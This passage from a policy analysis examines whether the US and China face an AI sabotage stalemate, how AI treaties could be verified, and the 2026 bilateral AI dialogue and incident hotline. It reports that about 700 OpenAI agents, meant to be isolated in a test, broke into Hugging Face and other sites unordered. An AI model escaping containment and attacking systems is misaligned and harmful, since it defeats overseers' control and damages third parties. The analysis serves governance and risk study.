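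The opportunity may not last that long. Only a few companies now make the most advanced chips, so a few governments could require new features in nearly all of them. Ansari expects this leverage to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. Those dates are one researcher's scenarios, but they would leave little time if work started late.

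Monitoring may not require new chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that inspectors could attach to existing hardware, such as taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure power use. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but would miss more. They recommend running small trials first, then having experts try to defeat the devices, and only then mass-producing them. They give no dates. The grants they list for related research in 2024 and 2025 add up to between $6 million and $14 million, and a government could easily spend many times that. Extra money would probably speed up the research more than the deployment, because owners keep their old chips for years.

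The checks don't have to be perfect either. Ansari thinks a government with a specialised laboratory could tamper with individual chips, but not plausibly with thousands. It would be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could later find, the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear equipment. A secret flaw inserted at the factory would be more serious, since it could affect a whole production run.

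People may be the quickest source of information. Baker and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and continued spying. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. There will be fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research, so whistleblowers and interviews are most useful early in a stalemate, and they may become less reliable before the new hardware is ready to replace them.

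### What could start before a treaty

Much of the slow work can start before an agreement is signed. MIRI's draft lists steps that governments could take now, including tracking chips, setting up hotlines, sharing the locations of large data centres and funding pilot projects that test verification from satellite data or public information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that researchers must start developing early for them to be useful later. This work can also help the diplomacy, because an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can verify it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

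The table gives rough totals, in years, for two kinds of agreement. An inspection agreement relies on visits and chip registers. A hardware agreement waits until new chips can report on their own use. The negotiating times come from SALT I and the test ban, and the 5.5 years for hardware is the low end of the published estimate. The other figures are guesses.

| Stage | Inspection agreement | Hardware agreement |
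|---|---|---|
| Agree on the danger | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiate terms | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Build verification | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Bring into force | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total, one stage after another | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| Total, if work on verification starts at once | 4 | 6.75 |

Starting the engineering immediately would save only six months on the inspection agreement but five and a half years on the hardware agreement. If the hardware took eight years, the hardware agreement would still need nine years in total. The two governments could sign an inspection agreement first and add the hardware when it was ready, which would give them some protection in the meantime.

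### Forecasts as deadlines

Counting from late 2026, the inspection agreement would take effect in late 2030. The hardware agreement would follow in 2033 with an early start, or in 2039 without one. Whether those dates are soon enough depends on when AI could start designing its own successors.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI's researchers cite independent experts whose median forecasts in 2025 for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

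Forecasts for general AI vary more widely. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

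The forecasts differ partly because Clark was talking only about AI research, whereas the institute asked about AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. AI could automate its own research long before it met that standard, so the earlier forecasts are more relevant to a stalemate. Clark and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in rapid progress, which is a reason to treat their dates with caution.

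The delay a stalemate would have to add depends on when AI can automate its own research. If it can do so by the end of 2028, the stalemate has to delay the use of such AI for about two years to allow time for the inspection agreement, or nearly five for the hardware agreement. If AI cannot do this until 2050, even the slowest path to a treaty leaves more than ten years to spare, and a stalemate is hardly needed. A stalemate is therefore most valuable if progress is fast, which is also when both governments have the least time to recognise that they are in one.

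### How a limit on computing weakens

A treaty can limit computing power much more easily than capability, which is hard to predict before training. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
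|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| 6 times | 6-fold | 36-fold | 216-fold |

At the lower rate, a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, well above the draft treaty's ban, would take only 10²⁴ three years later. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI's researchers warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

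The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so over three years the computing needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 6 to nearly 150. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly above this range, but AI that helps with research might make progress faster than the historical average.

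Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the historical gain appears only in large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly. A treaty that kept models small might therefore hold up better than the table suggests.

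The draft would restrict the research itself. Larger training runs could use only approved methods, and the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. The two governments would watch researchers partly through interviews and informants. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

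None of these restrictions would apply while the two countries were still negotiating. The draft's ban threshold is 100 times its approval threshold. To control the same capabilities, the ban would have to drop to today's approval threshold after a little over four years with a threefold gain each year, or after about two and a half years with a sixfold gain. After that, the treaty would have to ban work that the current draft allows without approval. Delay therefore makes the eventual agreement more intrusive and harder to sign, even if the stalemate holds.

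### The chance that a stalemate lasts

A simple model shows how the length of negotiations affects the odds. Suppose that a stalemate has a constant breakdown rate *h*, whether it ends in an attack, a breakout or a return to open racing. The chance that it survives for *T* years is then

exp(−*hT*).

At a rate of 0.1, a stalemate has about a 10% chance of collapsing in any one year and lasts ten years on average. At 0.25, the yearly chance is about 22% and the average life is four years. At 0.5, they are about 39% and two years. The table uses the length of the SALT I talks (2.5 years), the length of the test-ban talks (4.75 years), and the two totals for a hardware agreement.

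| Breakdown rate (*h*) | SALT I talks (2.5 years) | Test-ban talks (4.75 years) | Hardware agreement, early start (6.75 years) | Hardware agreement, late start (12.25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 62% | 51% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 9% | 3% | Below 1% |

These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody has observed a stalemate over superintelligence and there are no data from which to estimate *h*. Still, the rate *h* matters at least as much as the length of the talks. Talks as slow as those over the test ban have a better chance at a rate of 0.1 than talks as quick as SALT I have at 0.25.

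The rate would probably not stay constant. As AI became more capable, each side would have more to fear from coming second and less warning of a decisive advance. Sabotage would also become harder as developers learned to work without giant data centres. Ansari cites research showing that start-ups have already used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep pace with them.

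Other countries could also catch up. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other developers, the next one would probably reach them in a couple of years. A stalemate between the two would face the same problem, because neither has any reason to let a third country pass them both.

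If the breakdown rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 each year, rather than staying at 0.1, the stalemate's chance of lasting 2.5 years falls from 78% to 57%, and its chance of lasting 4.75 years falls from 62% to 20%. The drop is much larger for longer negotiations because they extend into the years when breakdown is most likely. The rate could instead fall with experience, since two governments may become better at handling each other after a few crises, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. But a rising rate is the safer assumption for planning, and it favours bringing an agreement into force early.

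### Small agreements first

Small agreements can make the stalemate less likely to break down while talks on a larger agreement continue. A hotline lets a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for sabotage. Advance notice of large training runs makes a harmless project less likely to look like a bid for dominance. A temporary cap on the largest runs would go further, because it would slow the shift in power that gives the weaker side a reason to strike.

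MIRI's draft outlines a hypothetical sequence of steps, without dates. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then add secure lines between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems, and notice of major training runs. The two countries would negotiate a ban and test ways of verifying it only after taking these steps.

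The survival model gives some idea of when such steps are worthwhile. At a breakdown rate of 0.25, a stalemate has a 30% chance of surviving 4.75 years of talks. If negotiators first spend a year on a small agreement that lowers the rate to 0.1, the chance of surviving until the end of the main talks rises to 48%, even though they finish a year later. If the small agreement lowers the rate only to 0.22, the chance falls to 27%, and negotiators would have done better to skip it. To make up for the lost year, the small agreement has to cut the rate by more than about a fifth, to below about 0.20.

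That is a demanding test for a vague statement of principles, which may change nothing in a crisis. A hotline is more likely to pass, because officials can set one up quickly while holding the main talks. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis.

A small agreement can also weaken the pressure for a larger one. The 1963 test ban removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and no comprehensive ban has ever taken effect. Leaders who signed a popular but limited AI agreement might likewise feel they had done enough.

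The best protection against this is to choose early measures that the later treaty will need anyway. A shared chip register or a team of trained inspectors would shorten the main AI talks, much as groundwork from START I shortened the New START talks. If the small agreement in the example also cut the main AI talks from 4.75 years to 3.5, the chance of surviving until they finished would rise from 48% to 55%.

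A good candidate is a joint trial in which American and Chinese inspectors each visit one of the other country's data centres and test monitoring devices there. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments and companies prove they are following rules without exposing their secrets. A trial at two sites would show whether that is true while little was at stake, and engineers would have time to fix whatever failed.

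## Are the United States and China in a stalemate now, and has it produced talks?

On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Bessent, who said the same day that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". American officials plainly expect to gain by trying to win, which neither country would expect in a stalemate.

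The two governments are still talking about AI. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement would be early evidence for MAIM if fear of sabotage had helped bring it about.

### The gap in models and chips

The company Artificial Analysis combines several tests of AI models into one score, its Intelligence Index. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, had the highest score, 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

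A gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months. The best American score had been 53 earlier in September, so the gap can change a lot within weeks. The index also leaves out unreleased models. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model that month after internal safety tests. The American lead may therefore be larger than the public scores suggest, though Chinese companies may have unpublished models too. A general score is also a poor measure of how well a model does AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence recursion. The six-month lead that MIRI's researchers assume is a reasonable guess.

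The gap in chips looks wider. The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies may buy, under licence, is the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia has since released two newer generations, and began shipping the second, Vera Rubin, in August. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He gave no measurement, and he has a political interest in showing that American restrictions work. Chinese companies can also rent better chips in other countries, and the shortage gives them a strong reason to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did.

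### Does either side feel stopped?

Neither government has publicly stated a policy of sabotaging the other's AI projects. The methods they use openly are economic. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent threatened in June to retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". That threat concerned trade, not sabotage of data centres.

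Governments do not publicize plans for secret attacks, so the public silence is weak evidence about what they could do. It is better evidence about whether the two countries deter each other, because a threat restrains only a government that knows about it. Either country could have warned the other privately, but if China has done so, the warning has had no visible effect on American policy.

The events of the summer did make AI companies look vulnerable. In July about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) describes how they coordinated it. The agents were supposed to be isolated inside a test, and nobody had ordered the attack. An intelligence agency trying to break into an AI company could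 presumably do at least as well, though breaking into a sharing platform is easier than ruining a closely guarded training run.

OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and again in September. These pauses are the clearest cases of a leading developer slowing down in 2026. OpenAI attributed them to the behaviour of its own agents and did not cite fear of a foreign government.

China's position is less clear. If Rendall and colleagues are right that it is not yet committed to reaching superintelligence, it may hold back for reasons unrelated to American threats, and it may not see American projects as a bid for dominance that it has to stop. In late 2026, the two countries therefore appear to be in a lopsided race in which each could probably damage the other's projects, but neither has let that risk change its plans.

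### Could a lead buy more time than a balance?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that democracies' lead gives them "breathing room" to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate globally. On this view, the United States can become more careful without waiting for a stalemate or for China's consent.

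This is attractive because a country with a comfortable lead has time to test a model for another three months, while a country level with its rival may feel that it doesn't. It also doesn't rely on threats of sabotage.

If the United States is six months ahead and China continues at its usual speed, the United States can give up only six months of progress before China catches up, however it spreads out the slowdown. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in six months (or twelve in Gan's example, where the follower depends on ideas from the leader). If they drop to half speed, the lead lasts a year. To make it last four years, about as long as an inspection agreement would need, they could slow down by only an eighth, and they would still make three and a half years' worth of progress in that time.

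Six months could be valuable if companies spent it fixing known safety problems just before an intelligence recursion, but it would not be enough time to negotiate with China from scratch. So Amodei's third step, global cooperation, has to be well advanced before time runs out on the first two.

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported in September that China's foreign ministry had rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown, warned against spreading panic, and said that AI should be open and benefit everyone. In July, Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

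China has a practical reason to be suspicious of a slowdown, whatever its leaders think of the risks of AI. If a slowdown begins while the United States is ahead, joining it could keep China behind. If China doesn't join, it can catch up, but American companies can speed up again as soon as it gets close. The Soviet Union put off missile talks until it had nearly as many missiles as the United States, and China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons today.

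Trump rejects the slowdown. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead, but only Amodei would give up some of that lead for safety.

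That difference also matters to China. Because of the commitment problem, China has the strongest reason to act early if its rival means to turn a lead into superintelligence. It would have less to fear if the rival were visibly using its lead to take precautions. But China would need to see those precautions for itself, because American companies' own announcements would not be enough. Evaluators inside those companies might help if some of them reported to a body that Beijing trusted, but that would be a much larger concession than Amodei's first step requires.

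The best evidence that a lead can help diplomacy comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. The United States was also far ahead when it signed the test ban. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A lead seems to make the leading country relaxed enough to accept small steps, but it does not make the other country willing to accept limits on what it needs to catch up.

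### What each view implies for export controls

The disagreement directly affects chip policy. If a lead is what buys time, the United States should try to slow China down, because each month of Chinese delay gives American companies another month to spend on safety. The table shows how long a six-month American lead would last if each country progressed at different speeds relative to its usual rate.

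| American speed | Lead lasts if China keeps full speed | Lead lasts if controls cut China to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | Indefinitely |

Controls extend a complete halt by only two months, but they extend a moderate slowdown by much more. In the bottom row, the United States could slow down by a quarter for as long as the controls kept working. This is the strongest argument for combining Amodei's approach with strict controls. The argument fails if American companies use China's delay to get further ahead, as Trump and Bessent want.

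A stalemate does not require equally good chips, since China could have much weaker AI and still have excellent hackers. Chip controls become dangerous when they convince Chinese leaders that they are about to fall behind for good. In Mueller's example, an American oil embargo helped persuade Japan to attack in 1941 while it still had fuel. If a balance buys time, the United States could keep its existing controls but should avoid sudden new ones during a crisis, and it could offer to relax some in return for inspections.

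On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump's cabinet disagrees about how far to go. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said that China should get only "older chips" and that he could accept selling it none, but he also said, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

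The new restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they may also make it harder to monitor, which would complicate any future agreement. Tight controls give China more reason to hurry with its own chip industry, which would leave governments less time to build monitoring into chips. When a Chinese company rents computing in a foreign data centre to train a model, the data centre's owner knows how much it has used. If the company moves that work to Chinese chips in China, the United States has to rely on spies to find out.

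### From nuclear control to an AI channel

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round. That November, in Peru, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, compares their statement with the broader understanding that Bessent announced two years later. The 2024 statement was easy to accept because neither country wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, and it did not limit the development of AI. It did show that the two governments could agree on a written statement about AI and weapons.

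The next steps came through trade diplomacy. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York, with tariffs and rare earths also on the agenda. Bessent had said he expected to discuss both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. He told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he wanted protocols for the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups.

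Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two leaders confirmed what Bessent and He had arranged. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

The two governments count the meetings differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue had taken place in New York, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the November meeting the "next round". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American side described the November talks as the first. This disagreement was harmless, as was the one over the terms "AI" and "SI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump claimed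 Xi liked his term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The two countries disagree more seriously about who should make the rules. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, which is close to what Trump means by globalist regulation. Direct talks between the two countries are the only format both currently accept.

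### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

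Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change in his public position, since in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

Bessent's announcement about military AI was more specific, but the administration has not explained what would count as human involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and lets AI choose the targets, or that a commander has to confirm every strike. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but that statement was in writing.

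Both armed forces also want AI to make them faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army hopes AI will let it decide and act before its opponents can. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington.

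It is not yet clear whether the promised November round took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, so the round could have taken place at the summit. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November, and an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described it as upcoming. As of late November, no public report confirmed that officials had met on the 27th or described any result. The known results from November are an oral understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails.

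### What brought the two sides together

Fear of accidents explains much of the agenda. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. When Bessent described the talks in September, he listed runaway agents first among the risks. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would happen if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have a reliable way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to meet a similar need.

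In LaRoche's example, a government also negotiates out of fear of its rival, but it fears that the rival might mistake an accident for an attack, rather than attack its data centres on purpose as under MAIM. An incident channel is useful for preventing that kind of mistake but does much less to prevent a deliberate attack.

Bessent's account of the danger has been inconsistent. In September he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. In November he said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. That is wrong, because the best-known attack of the year came from an American company's agents. His later claim makes the dialogue look more like a way to restrain China than a response to a shared problem. It also suggests that alarm over the July attack may already be fading.

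Wider diplomacy explains when the talks took place and who led them. A Chinese vice premier and the US treasury secretary led them through the channel for trade negotiations, in a year when Trump and Xi planned to meet four times. Both leaders wanted results to announce. They also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That article quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks farm sales are much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. But an exchange of views on AI is almost as easy to agree to as a farm deal, as long as neither side asks for limits.

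Domestic politics may also have helped. KJZZ notes that Trump was facing criticism over technology outages when he announced the guardrails, and had replaced the White House's cyber director after the outages. It adds that voters in both parties had just shown their opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres.

If fear of sabotage had driven the talks, the two sides would probably be discussing which projects might provoke an attack, whether inspectors could visit large data centres, and how close either country was to an intelligence recursion. None of this appears in the public accounts. Officials might be discussing it in secret, but they would have little reason to hide an interest in inspections while announcing an interest in guardrails. The AI talks can be explained without a stalemate. Most likely, the trade talks gave officials a place to discuss AI, and the summer's accidents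 gave them an urgent reason to do so.

The talks don't have to wait for a stalemate, but they depend on a friendly relationship between two leaders and on a truce that is due to expire in January. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." A dispute over tariffs could therefore end the talks.

### The next items on the agenda

The incident channel needs a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Who answers is as important as the definition. Economic officials arranged the channel, but if American agents got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to hear from someone who knew what American military hackers were doing.

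Scholars have already done some of the groundwork on definitions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is modest but useful, because the two governments have yet to agree on what to call the technology. Unofficial talks cannot bind anyone, but they let former officials explore proposals without committing their governments.

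The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, and both countries could adopt similar rules without inspecting each other. But rules that apply only at release would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during a test inside OpenAI, or an intelligence recursion, which would also begin inside a company, long before any release. The two governments could start by requiring companies to isolate their most capable agents during tests and to report escapes within a fixed number of hours. The governments could then share those reports through the incident channel.

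They could also run drills in which each side pretends that one of its own agents has entered the other's electricity network, and measures how long it takes to reach an official with the authority to explain.
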